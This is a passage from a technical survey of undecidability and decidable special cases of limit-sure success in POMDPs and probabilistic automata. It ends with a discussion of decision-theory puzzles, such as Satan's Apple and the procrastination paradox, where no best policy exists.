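*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) applied the earlier results to planning. It showed that no algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold, and proved similar results for POMDPs with discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate the best value, but it cannot always determine whether that value is above or below a threshold. According to Rote, the longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic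 optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), also gives in detail the proof that Condon and Lipton had only sketched in their conference paper.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025) proves that the threshold question is undecidable even for a fixed automaton with seven states and a threshold of 1/7, where only the starting distribution varies. In planning terms, there is a seven-state world, completely known to the agent, for which no algorithm can decide for every initial belief whether some blind plan succeeds with probability above 1/7.

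Six states are enough if each state can have its own probability of acceptance. Rote (2024) finds that Fijalkow's construction turns d states into 2d + 3 and also works for automata of this kind, so the value 1 problem is undecidable for 15 states. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the automaton has only one random transition.

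The value 1 problem is also harder than the threshold question. If some word has an acceptance probability above the threshold, a program that tries every word will eventually find it, so the program can confirm a "yes", though not a "no". For the value 1 problem, the program can find a word with probability above 0.99, then one above 0.999, and so on, but no finite number of such words proves that the value is one. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, places the problem at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by difficulty. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is at the first level. A device that solved the halting problem could check whether some word has probability above 1 − ε for any single ε, but it would have infinitely many values of ε to check.

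### No computable bound on the time needed

If a POMDP has value one, then for every ε > 0 some policy reaches the target within a finite number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε. No algorithm can, for all POMDPs, calculate in advance how many steps this takes, or even a loose upper bound.

Suppose an algorithm could take any POMDP and output a number T such that, if the value is one, some policy reaches the target within T steps with probability at least 3/4. We could then distinguish POMDPs with value one from those with value at most 1/2.

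1. Compute T.
2. Go through all deterministic T-step policies, of which there are finitely many, and compute the best success probability.
3. Answer "yes" if it is at least 3/4, and "no" otherwise.

If the value is one, the answer is "yes" by the guarantee. If the value is at most 1/2, no policy reaches 3/4, so the answer is "no". This contradicts Fijalkow's theorem, so the algorithm for T cannot exist.

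Consequently, for any formula that a computer can evaluate, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n states, some POMDPs with value one need more steps than the formula gives to reach a 75 percent chance of success. When almost-sure success is possible, by contrast, a computer can calculate a sufficient number of steps from the model, using the bound N · ln(1/ε)/c from the algorithm's correctness proof.

For the same reason, failing to find a good plan does little to show that the value is below one. In the check automaton with x = 0.51, the value is one, but even the best plan with a trillion letters succeeds with a probability of only about 80 percent. In other POMDPs, the best success probability may stay close to 50 percent up to far greater plan lengths before it improves. If somebody has proved by other means that the value is one, trying longer and longer plans is certain to produce a plan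 that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε > 0.

### Errors in the model

In the check automaton, whether success is limit-sure depends on the exact value of x. The automaton's value is 1/2 if x is 0.5, but one if x is 0.500001. An engineer estimating x from data may struggle to tell which case applies. By Raskin and Sankur's bound, about 92,000 samples are enough to distinguish 0.51 from 0.5 with a 1 percent chance of error. More samples are needed as x gets closer to 1/2, and no finite number can prove that x is exactly 1/2.

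The success probability of a fixed finite plan has no such jump. The plan for x = 0.6, with 18 *sim* per round and 158,000 rounds, still succeeds with probability 99.6 percent if x is really 0.59, about 80 percent if x is 0.55, and about 23 percent if x is 0.5. The value jumps because the plan can be different for each x and can have any length.

Almost-sure success, by contrast, depends only on which transitions exist, so it is impossible in the check automaton for any x strictly between 0 and 1. A "yes" answer about almost-sure success can still be wrong if the model omits a single rare transition, as with the light that sometimes comes on above wet glue. In that case success remains limit-sure, because the agent can ignore the light and wait longer.

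Other missing transitions rule out both kinds of success. Suppose the world has a one-in-a-billion chance of moving to the dead end at every step before the agent reaches the target. Then no policy can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. The practical effect depends on how many steps the agent needs to reach the target.

| Problem | Value without breakdowns | Best success probability with breakdowns |
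|---|---|---|
| Joint with the light | 1 | above 99.99999 percent |
| Check automaton, x = 0.6 | 1 | 99.9 percent |
| Check automaton, x = 0.51 | 1 | 68 percent |

An agent that waits for the light needs 12 steps on average, so a breakdown is very unlikely. With x = 0.51, rounds with 173 *sim* now carry too high a risk of a breakdown. The agent's best choice is 20 per round, which makes left only about twice as likely as right. For the joint, leaving breakdowns out of the model leads to the wrong answer about whether success with probability one is possible, but the model's prediction is still almost exactly right. For the automaton with x = 0.51, leaving them out makes the prediction useless.

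### When the probabilities are unknown

The jump at x = 1/2 means that the answer to the value 1 problem can depend on tiny differences in the probabilities, but *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2014) shows that this is not why the problem is undecidable. The paper studies automata that specify which transitions are possible but leave their probabilities open. For some of these automata, the answer depends on the probabilities chosen. For example, if the check automaton stays on the left with probability x and on the right with an independently chosen probability y, its value is one exactly when x is greater than y.

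The theorem concerns automata whose value is one either for every choice of probabilities or for none. No algorithm can answer "yes" for all automata of the first kind and "no" for all of the second, even if it may give either answer for all other automata.

The proof starts from automata whose only random steps are fair coin tosses, for which the value 1 problem is already undecidable. It replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads with an unknown probability λ. The automaton tosses this coin twice. Heads followed by tails counts as heads, and tails followed by heads counts as tails. Both have probability λ(1 − λ), so the result is fair. If the two tosses match, the automaton tosses twice more. With λ = 0.9, a pair of tosses gives a result only 18 percent of the time, but the probability that none of 35 pairs gives a result is below 0.001.

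The construction sends every random step through a single shared transition, so that all of them use the same coin. With two coins of different bias, the agent might gain an advantage that the original automaton did not offer, as it does when x is greater than y. The construction also checks the order of the letters, so that the agent cannot get arbitrarily close to success by using the coin in the wrong place. If the original automaton has value one, the new one has value one for every choice of probabilities, and otherwise it has value one for none.

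Fijalkow and colleagues give the example of a digital chip whose internal state nobody can observe. An engineer knows the chip's wiring and wants an input sequence that resets it with probability arbitrarily close to one, although some components may fail. No algorithm can decide for every such chip whether this is possible for all failure probabilities, or for at least some. Both questions remain undecidable even if the engineer has measured the failure probabilities to within a given margin of error, however small.

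## Restricted models in which the question can be answered

The undecidability proof depends on a blind agent that uses plans of unlimited length to compare two vanishing probabilities. Five restrictions each rule this out, one by limiting the agent's memory and the other four by limiting the model. Only one of the five, the occasional announcement of the true state, makes limit-sure and almost-sure success the same. Under the other four, the two can still differ, but an algorithm can analyse the difference.

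### Fixed memory

Suppose the agent has no memory and observes nothing. Its policy is then a list of probabilities, one for each action. In their 2024 paper on small-memory policies, Asadi and colleagues prove that rank policies are sufficient for limit-sure success in this setting. A rank policy assigns a rank (0, 1, 2 and so on) to each action it uses, and the agent plays an action of rank k with probability proportional to εᵏ.

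For the glued joint, if *wait* has rank 0 and *commit* has rank 1, the agent waits with probability 1/(1 + ε) and commits with probability ε/(1 + ε). Its success probability is 1/(1 + 2ε), which tends to one as ε falls to zero. If both actions had rank 0, the agent would succeed with probability 1/3 for every ε.

Some tasks need more than two ranks. Suppose the agent must also lift the joint after unclamping it, and lifting it while it is clamped breaks it. The agent must wait much more often than it unclamps, and unclamp much more often than it lifts. With ranks 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.01, the agent succeeds with probability 0.97, and a small enough ε brings this as close to one as desired. If unclamping and lifting had the same rank, the agent would lift too early at least half the time.

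Asadi and colleagues start from any sequence of memoryless policies whose success probabilities tend to one. By a theorem of logic, there is then another such sequence in which each action's probability is a power series in ε, possibly with fractional exponents. Only the lowest exponent of each power series affects whether success tends to one. These lowest exponents satisfy a finite system of linear inequalities. The system therefore also has a solution in whole numbers that are short enough to write down, and these numbers are the ranks.

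A computer can check proposed ranks in polynomial time. When ε is small, the world may cycle within a group of states many times before leaving it. The algorithm treats each group as one unit, finds the exits with the lowest total rank, and looks for larger groups that these exits connect. A model with n states has at most 2n − 1 groups. Success is limit-sure if the world, following only the lowest-rank exits, cannot get stuck anywhere except in the target. From wet glue, the lowest-rank exit leads to set glue, whose only exit leads to the target. Committing while the glue is wet has a higher rank, so its probability approaches zero as ε does.

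The method also works for agents that receive observations. It replaces each action with instructions of the form "if you see z, do a", which have no effect after any other observation. For an agent with a fixed number of memory states, the method guesses the rule that updates the memory, then treats the memory state as part of the observation.

A computer can quickly check a short proposed policy, so the problem is in NP. Asadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into POMDPs. For a formula such as "(A or not B or D) and (B or not C or not D)", the POMDP picks one of the m bracketed clauses at random and shows the agent the names of its variables one at a time. The agent declares each variable true or false, and it reaches the target as soon as a declaration makes the clause true. An agent without memory cannot tell which clause it is in, so it must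 treat A the same way in every clause. If some assignment makes the formula true, the agent can always succeed by using it. If none does, every memoryless policy fails with probability at least 1/m.

A fixed threshold appears to make the problem harder. Finding out whether a memoryless policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 on the glued joint requires solving (1 − e)/(1 + e) ≥ 0.9, where e is the probability of committing. Larger models give systems of polynomial equations and inequalities with many unknowns. Asadi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the threshold question is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP. For unrestricted policies, however, the value 1 problem is harder than the threshold question.

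A "no" answer under this restriction rules out only policies with the given amount of memory. In the check automaton with x = 0.6, an agent without memory that plays *check* with probability e succeeds with probability (e + 0.6(1 − e))/(1 + e). This never exceeds 0.6, although the value for unrestricted policies is one. The agent needs memory to count how often it has played *sim*.

### Leaktight automata

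The next restriction applies to blind POMDPs and leaves the agent's memory unlimited. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) uses an algorithm that replaces probabilities with arrows. For each action, the algorithm builds a graph with an arrow from state s to state t if the action can lead from s to t. It then builds further graphs in two ways until neither produces a new one.

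- It joins two graphs, which corresponds to carrying out one plan after another. The new graph has an arrow from s to t if the first graph leads from s to some state and the second leads from there to t.
- It iterates a graph that stays the same when joined to itself, which corresponds to repeating a plan more and more often. The new graph keeps only the arrows to recurrent states, from which the world can always return after a further repetition. The probability of being in any other state tends to zero.

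The resulting collection of graphs is the Markov monoid of the automaton. It is finite because n states allow at most 2^(n²) graphs. The algorithm returns "yes" if, in some graph, all arrows from the initial state lead to accepting states. For the glued joint, it finds such a graph in two steps.

| Plan | Arrows from wet glue | Arrows from set glue |
|---|---|---|
| Wait once | to wet, to set | to set |
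| Wait more and more often | to set | to set |
| Wait more and more often, then commit | to the target | to the target |

The algorithm's "yes" answers are correct for every automaton, because each graph describes the limit of an actual series of plans, but its "no" answers can be wrong. The check automaton has the same arrows for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the algorithm must give the same answer for all these x. That answer is "no", since the value is only 1/2 when x is at most 1/2. This is wrong for x = 0.6, where the value is 1.

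Fijalkow and colleagues trace such mistakes to leaks. Suppose the agent plays *check* and then *sim* n times, and then does the same again. It gets from the start to the target with probability xⁿ/2, which tends to zero as n grows but is always positive. In the limit the world seems to stay at the start forever, but a little probability leaks into the target each time. Some also leaks into the dead end, with probability (1 − x)ⁿ/2. The value depends on which leak is faster, which the arrows do not show.

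In general, a leak is a sequence of plans with two states that are both recurrent in the limit, where the probability of moving from one to the other tends to zero but is never zero. An automaton without leaks is leaktight. The glued joint is leaktight because wet glue is the only state with random transitions, and that state is not recurrent, since the probability that the glue stays wet is at most 1/2 after any wait.

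For leaktight automata, the algorithm's "no" answers are also correct. The proof breaks each word into nested pieces, with a bound on the number of levels that holds for words of any length. Each level at worst squares the smallest probability an arrow can represent, so every word has a graph whose arrows all have probability at least B, where B > 0 is the same for all words. If a word fails with probability below B, its graph has no arrow from the initial state to a rejecting state, and the algorithm finds that graph. The value of a leaktight automaton is therefore either one or at most 1 − B. This resembles the floor for safety objectives, except that a value of one need not be attained.

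The value 1 problem is PSPACE-complete for leaktight automata. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the automaton, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be translated efficiently into it. An extension of the algorithm also remembers the arrows that iteration has deleted, which lets it check whether an automaton is leaktight. Both the algorithm and its extension use only arrows, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cannot change either answer. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the class of leaktight automata strictly contains all the other classes for which the problem was then known to be decidable. In his 2014 survey, Fijalkow therefore called the Markov monoid algorithm the "most correct" one known.

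### Revealing POMDPs

A POMDP is revealing if, each time the agent visits a state, it has a positive probability of learning for certain which state it is in. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi and colleagues prove that such a POMDP has a best policy for every parity objective, including reachability. If the value is one, the best policy succeeds with probability one, so limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide.

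To make the glued joint revealing, suppose that after every action a sensor reports the true state with probability 0.1 and otherwise reports nothing. As with the light, the agent can wait until it learns that the glue has set and then commit, which succeeds with probability one. By the theorem, however rarely the sensor reports the state, success with probability one is possible whenever success with probability arbitrarily close to one is, but the policy that achieves it may take longer than a user wants. If the sensor reported the state with probability one in a million, the agent would wait about a million times for a report, whereas 20 waits without a sensor already bring the probability of failure below one in a million.

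The proof extends the argument for fully observed MDPs. The agent picks at random among the actions that do not lower the expected value.

1. With probability at least δ, the next state is announced, where δ is the smallest positive probability of any combination of next state and observation.
2. From a known state, some sequence of at most n actions with no loss leads to the target or to a state from which the target is out of reach, where n is the number of states. With m actions to choose from, the agent takes each step of it, and hears the next state announced, with probability at least δ/m.
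3. With probability at least δ, a further announcement confirms where the agent has ended up.

The agent therefore finishes within any n + 2 steps with probability at least δ²(δ/m)ⁿ, whatever its belief at the start of those steps. If it keeps going, it finishes with probability one and loses nothing on the way.

This also gives a computable bound on the time needed, which does not exist for POMDPs in general. For the joint with the sensor, n = 4, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, and the bound for a 99 percent chance of success is about 28 billion steps. The policy that waits for the announcement needs 46. Asadi and colleagues use the bound to approximate the value with an exponential-time algorithm. It works backwards from the last step over a finite grid of beliefs and rounds each new belief to a nearby grid point. Deciding limit-sure success is EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives, as is deciding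 almost-sure success.

It matters that every state has a chance of being announced. Belly and colleagues also study weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the agent almost surely learns the exact state again and again, but perhaps only in certain states. Suppose that during each wait, with probability 1/2, someone visibly replaces the joint with a freshly glued one. Otherwise, wet glue sets with probability 1/2 as before. The agent can also see whether a joint has held or broken, so it keeps learning the exact state whatever it does. Yet after n waits without a replacement, the glue is still wet with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and no announcement ever confirms that it has set. The agent can wait for a long enough run without a replacement and then commit, so success is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

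Limit-sure success remains undecidable even for this class. One can replace the joint with any blind task that visibly restarts with probability 1/2 at each step. The agent repeats its plan until it gets through without a restart, so the value is the same as for the original task. Belly and colleagues use such restarts to prove that almost-sure success is undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs with parity objectives that use the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

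### Multiple environments

In a multiple-environment MDP, the agent sees the state but does not know which of finitely many sets of transition probabilities applies. The set that applies never changes. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment for two indistinguishable populations.

A robot is in a yard whose floor is either rough or smooth. The two floors look the same, but the robot's wheels slip on 10 percent of moves if the floor is rough and on 30 percent if it is smooth. Of the two ramps out of the yard, one is safe only if the floor is rough and the other only if it is smooth. The robot can drive around for any length of time and count its slips. By Raskin and Sankur's bound, about 230 moves are enough to identify the floor with an error probability of at most 1 percent. As with the tiger, success is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

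The yard makes the testing risk-free. In an MDP, an end component is a set of states, with some actions for each, in which the agent can stay forever and move between any two states. Raskin and Sankur look for sets that are end components in both environments, which they call double end components (Fijalkow et al., 2026).

- Some action in the set has different probabilities in the two environments. The agent can repeat it until it is as confident as it likes, and then follow the best policy for the environment it has identified.
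- All actions in the set have the same probabilities in both. Staying there teaches the agent nothing, so the algorithm can replace the whole set with a simple gadget that keeps only the ways out.

Outside such sets, a transition may be possible in only one environment, and an agent that sees this transition knows for certain which environment it is in.

Raskin and Sankur's work, which first appeared in 2014, gives polynomial-time algorithms for almost-sure and limit-sure success when there are two environments. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen, Raskin and Sankur (2025) prove that deciding whether the value is one is PSPACE-complete for any finite number of environments, and takes polynomial time if that number is fixed. They also give an algorithm that approximates values below one, but it needs doubly exponential memory.

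These results concern the worst case, so a policy must do well in every environment. If the environments instead have known prior probabilities, the model is an ordinary POMDP, and its value is an average over the environments. The choice between the worst case and the average matters only when the value is below one, so it does not affect limit-sure success. If an environment has prior probability μ and a policy fails with overall probability at most ε, then it fails in that environment with probability at most ε/μ, which tends to zero as ε does. With a prior of 1 percent, for example, an overall failure rate of 0.01 percent guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 percent in that environment.

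### Posterior-deterministic POMDPs

In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The transition may still be random, but the observation must then reveal which successor occurred. Once the agent knows the state, it can track it from then on. Each state in the belief support has at most one successor after a given action and observation, so the support can shrink but never grow.

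The glued joint doesn't satisfy this condition. Wet glue may or may not set during a wait, and the agent sees the same thing either way, so the support grows from {wet} to {wet, set}. The tiger problem in which opening a door ends the game satisfies the condition because the tiger stays where it is. All multiple-environment MDPs with a prior also satisfy it, because the visible state is observed and the environment never changes.

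Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every POMDP in this class to any precision. The obvious method, exploring the tree of possible beliefs to increasing depths, can fail because its lower and upper bounds may never meet. At each depth, the lower bound is the best probability of reaching the target within that depth, and the upper bound assumes that all unfinished branches succeed. If listening for the tiger is right only 50 percent of the time, the lower bound stays at 1/2, while the upper bound stays at 1 because the agent can always listen again.

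The algorithm therefore looks for end components made of belief supports instead of states. In the tiger problem, the belief support {left, right} and the action *listen* form such a component, because listening never changes the support.

- If listening is right 85 percent of the time, the observations distinguish the two positions. By staying long enough, the agent can learn the position with any confidence below one. The algorithm splits the belief into its two possibilities, each of which has value one, and finds that the value is one.
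- If listening is right 50 percent of the time, the positions are indistinguishable and the belief never changes. Only the ways out matter. Opening either door succeeds with probability 1/2, so that is the value.

In a larger problem, the agent may be able to tell groups of states apart but not the states within a group, so it can learn only which group contains the hidden state. The algorithm also drops states whose probability has become tiny, because otherwise the agent's chance of leaving a set of supports could shrink towards zero along a branch and prevent the bounds from converging. All of this depends on the agent never losing information about the hidden state. If the state could change unseen, old evidence would go out of date while the agent gathered more.

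Given v and ε > 0, an algorithm can distinguish a value of at least v + ε from a value below v in triply exponential time. With v = 1 − ε, it distinguishes a value of one from any value below 1 − ε. However small ε is, the algorithm may fail to distinguish a value of one from a value between 1 − ε and one, so approximation alone does not decide limit-sure success. For multiple-environment MDPs with a prior, the results above show that it is decidable whether the value is exactly one.

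### Comparison

| Restriction | What an algorithm can do about limit-sure success | Can success be limit-sure but not almost-sure? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | decide it for policies with that much memory; NP-complete | yes (glued joint) |
| Leaktight automata | decide it; PSPACE-complete | yes (glued joint) |
| Revealing POMDPs | decide it; EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives | no |
| Multiple environments | decide it; PSPACE-complete, polynomial for a fixed number of environments | yes (robot in the yard) |
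| Posterior-deterministic POMDPs | approximate the value; triply exponential time | yes (tiger) |

One can easily check whether a model is revealing or posterior-deterministic by going through its transitions one by one. Belly and colleagues show that checking whether a model is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete.

### Using the same methods on other POMDPs

Some of these methods are also useful outside their own class of models. A rank policy that passes the check proves limit-sure success in any POMDP, and a "yes" from the Markov monoid algorithm proves it in any blind POMDP. If neither method gives such a proof, limit-sure success may still be possible.

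Revealing POMDPs can be used to rule out limit-sure success in other POMDPs. Belly and colleagues suggest taking any POMDP and adding a small probability that each new state is announced to the agent. If the agent also keeps its original observations, it can ignore the announcements, so they cannot lower the value. If no policy succeeds with probability one in the new version, none does in the original, and the theorem of Asadi and colleagues implies that the new version's value is below one. The original's value is then also below one, so limit-sure success is impossible there too.

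Belly and colleagues recommend trying the fully observed version first, because it can be solved in polynomial time. The revealing version rules out more problems. Suppose chance picks one of two buttons as the right one and the agent must press a button at the next step. An agent that sees everything always succeeds, but one that only sometimes hears an announcement must sometimes guess, so the revealing version correctly gives the answer "no". In the tiger problem with useless listening, the revealing version is inconclusive. The original value is 1/2, but with announcements the agent can listen until it knows where the tiger is, which raises the value to one.

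## Choosing a policy when none is best

Even when a proof or an algorithm shows that success is limit-sure, the agent still has to choose a policy. In the glued-joint example, an agent that waits n times and then commits succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Waiting once more before committing always raises this probability, but an agent that waits forever never succeeds.

### The argument

Four plausible statements cannot all be true of an agent in this position.

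1. The agent cares only about its probability of success.
2. For every policy, the agent knows another that succeeds with higher probability.
3. It is irrational to choose an option while knowing that a better one is available.
4. In every situation, at least one of the available options is rational.

If the agent cares only about success, then for every policy it could choose, it knows of a better one. Every choice is therefore irrational, which contradicts the last statement. Refusing to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to waiting forever, which is at least as bad as any other policy.

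The second statement is a mathematical fact about the joint, so we must reject one of the others. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reject the last one in some cases. Suppose God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, and each extra year is worth as much as the one before. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, and three is better still. They hold that we can rank the choices this way but should set aside the question of which choice is rational.

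The argument also has a step-by-step version. At every step, waiting once more and then committing is better than committing now, so the agent waits forever. Its mistake is to assume that it will commit at the next step, when the same reasoning will make it wait again. Arntzenius and colleagues find a similar mistake in a puzzle about a man in Purgatory. God promises him two days in Heaven for each day he spends in Hell. His time in Heaven will begin once he stops accepting days in Hell. He accepts every offer and stays in Hell forever, because he never considers which later offers he will accept.

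Even an agent that predicts its own later choices has a problem. Suppose it has waited at least once and always does what is best given a forecast of the steps at which it would commit if it were still waiting.

- If the forecast contains two or more such steps, then at the earlier one it would be better to wait for the later one.
- If the forecast contains exactly one, then at any step after it the agent would expect never to commit, so it would be better to commit at once.
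- If the forecast contains none, it is better to commit now.

In each case the agent would act differently from the forecast, so no forecast of its behaviour can be correct as long as the agent reconsiders at every step.

### Wine, a trust, an apple and a button

John Pollock's *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), gives a simpler example. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, unlike a normal fine wine, which eventually goes bad. Its owner has no best day to drink it because, as with the joint, every further day of waiting improves the result, but waiting forever yields nothing. The wine involves no chance or hidden state, so an agent can lack a best option even when it knows everything. The owner knows how good the wine is and gets a good drink whenever he opens the bottle, whereas an agent that commits gets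 either a sound joint or a broken one.

Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, applies the problem to people who want to do as much good as possible. In the case, as Clark (2012) describes it in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, a trust will spend its money on fighting famine and poverty when it ends, and the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If the world lasts forever, ending the trust later always helps more people, but a trust that never ends helps nobody. Again, the trustees can always do better by postponing a single act, but the money has no upper limit, unlike the joint's probability of success.

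In Satan's Apple, the main example of Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible. She may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1 than refusing it, and the same is true of every other piece. But as with the joint, the endless series of improvements is a disaster, because Eve loses the Garden if she takes every piece.

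Eve's reason for taking a piece, however, does not depend on what she does later. If she expects to take all the other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have this one. An agent that expects to wait forever, by contrast, has a reason to commit now. Committing also ends the agent's problem for good, while Eve can refuse one piece and then take the next.

The procrastination paradox comes from logic, and Yudkowsky (2013) wrote it up in *The Procrastination Paradox* after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). There is one agent for each time step, and at least one has to press a button. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. If each agent also trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason that its successor will either press the button or have proved that someone later will, so it need not press. Every agent reasons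 this way, so nobody presses the button.

As with the joint, there is no deadline, and delaying forever fails. But here, pressing the button at once is as good as pressing it later. A best policy exists, and the agents miss it because each one trusts a promise and passes it on.

The note traces the failure to a theorem about infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true, then the theories are true only of number systems with extra elements that come after every ordinary number. In such a system, "someone presses the button at some time" can be true even though nobody presses it at any ordinary time. If the series is finite, the last agent has no successor to trust, so it has to press the button.

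According to the title of a companion note by Benja Fallenstein, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), an endless series of sound theories can exist in which each proves only that the next is consistent (free of contradictions). A proof of consistency is not enough to justify leaving the button to others, because a consistent theory can prove that someone will press it when nobody will.

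*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes one way out of a similar paradox about washing the dishes. Someone who assumes they will never do a task unless they do it now has a reason to do it now. This assumption works for the button, where acting early loses nothing, but with the joint it would make the agent commit after a single wait, with only a 50 percent chance of success.

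### Accepting a small epsilon

One answer is to choose any policy whose probability of failure is below some small ε. Similarly, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest picking a large number when there is a least upper bound on how well the agent can do. This means giving up the claim that it is always irrational to choose an option while knowing of a better one, but the agent knows how much it can be missing. After 20 waits, the probability of failure is below one in a million, so no other policy can improve the probability of success by more than that.

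But choosing ε raises the same problem as choosing a policy. The agent can halve ε by waiting once more, and if waiting carries no penalty, it has no reason to stop at any particular value.

Arntzenius and colleagues also ask what would cause someone to choose one lifespan over another, and compare this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. The ass will go to one of them rather than die of indecision. The comparison makes it plausible that an agent can choose without a decisive reason, but it does not justify the choice, because the bales are equally good, whereas an agent that stops after 20 waits knows that 21 would be better.

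The answer also requires an upper bound on the good that the trust can do. Without one, no date is within ε of the best possible result.

### Satisficing

To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Satisficing needs a standard for "good enough" but doesn't need an upper bound, so it can also work for the trust.

Clark recommends it there, but he would end the trust when it has enough money to wipe out famine and poverty, rather than on the first acceptable date. If this would now cost 100 times what the trust holds, and the trust grows by 5 percent a year while the cost grows by 3 percent, the trust will have enough in about 240 years. Clark accepts that the trust could do more good by waiting longer, but he considers it defensible to stop once it has achieved its aim. *The philanthropist's paradox* points out that there may be no such date if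 the cost grows faster than the money.

The joint has no comparable stopping point, because no number of waits reduces the probability of failure to zero. A carpenter can instead base a standard on the joint's intended use. If it is part of a chair whose wood splits in one case out of a hundred, reducing the glue's failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the chair's overall failure rate only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. The carpenter may reasonably consider this improvement too small to matter, but if waiting has no downside, satisficing gives no reason to refuse it.

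Satisficing is easier to defend when the options are hard to compare, as in Clark's example of the pleasure of a good short story and that of a backrub. A satisficing agent doesn't have to work out which is worth more. For the joint, the comparison is trivial, because the agent can calculate every probability and knows that waiting once more is better.

Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, argues that rational choice does not aim to find an optimal plan, under any definition of optimality. In his alternative, "locally global planning", decision-making is a process that never ends and has no precise target. This suits problems that have no best policy, but the agent still has to stop improving its plan at some point, because it will wait forever if it adopts a more patient plan each time it is about to commit.

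### Binding oneself in advance

The agent could set a timer, which nobody can reset, to remove the clamp after six waits. It would then have no later choice to make, so it would not need to predict its own behaviour.

Binding solves only this part of the problem, since the agent still has to decide how long to set the timer. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about Eve. If she can bind herself at the start, she can avoid disaster by limiting herself to the first million pieces, but there is no best plan to bind herself to.

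An intention to stop after a million pieces is not enough for Eve, because she would still have a good reason to take another. The agent with the joint has the same difficulty when its planned moment arrives. An intention is more useful in the button case, because an agent that intends to press the button at once gains nothing by changing its mind.

Arntzenius and colleagues add that Eve's binding must be extremely robust. Suppose that, after she decides to stop, there is an independent chance of one in ten million that she takes each later piece anyway. She faces infinitely many pieces, so with probability one she takes infinitely many and loses the Garden. The same kind of slip helps with the joint, because the agent needs to commit only once. An agent that means to wait forever but commits by accident with probability one in ten million at each step behaves like the agent without memory,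 and it fails only about twice in ten million cases.

If Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice cannot influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They blame the disaster on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) objects to the principle behind this defence, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

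*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) shows that agents in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together cause a loss. Suppose the agent plans to wait once, and a trader offers to let it wait twice for a fee of 1/8 of the joint's worth. The second wait raises its probability of success by 1/4, so the agent accepts. A third wait costs 1/16 and adds 1/8, and so on. If the agent accepts every offer, it pays 1/4 of the joint's worth in total and never commits. An agent that has bound itself to any particular stopping time cannot accept these offers.

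### Charging for delay

The last option is to change the objective so that success is worth less the later it comes. This guarantees that a best policy exists, as a deadline would, but without a fixed cut-off.

Suppose each wait leaves a fraction g of the joint's worth. Waiting n times and then committing is then worth

gⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

Another wait halves the probability of failure but multiplies the worth by g. It is worthwhile if gⁿ⁺¹(1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) is greater than gⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which simplifies to

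2⁻ⁿ > 2(1 − g)/(2 − g).

When g is close to one, the right-hand side is about 2(1 − g), so the agent should wait until its probability of failure is below about twice the fraction of the worth lost per wait.

| g | Lost per wait | Best number of waits | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | 87.5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6 | 98.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 9 | 99.8% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 13 | 99.99% |

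The penalty for delay thus determines how much risk the agent accepts. With g = 0.99, six waits are worth 0.927, compared with 0.921 for five and 0.925 for seven. A fixed penalty per wait has much the same effect. If each wait subtracts 1 percent of the joint's original worth, six waits are again best.

This approach still requires a choice, of g instead of ε. But the agent can often derive g from facts about its situation, whereas the original problem gives no reason to prefer one ε to another. As g approaches one, the best number of waits grows without bound, and at g = 1 there is again no best policy.

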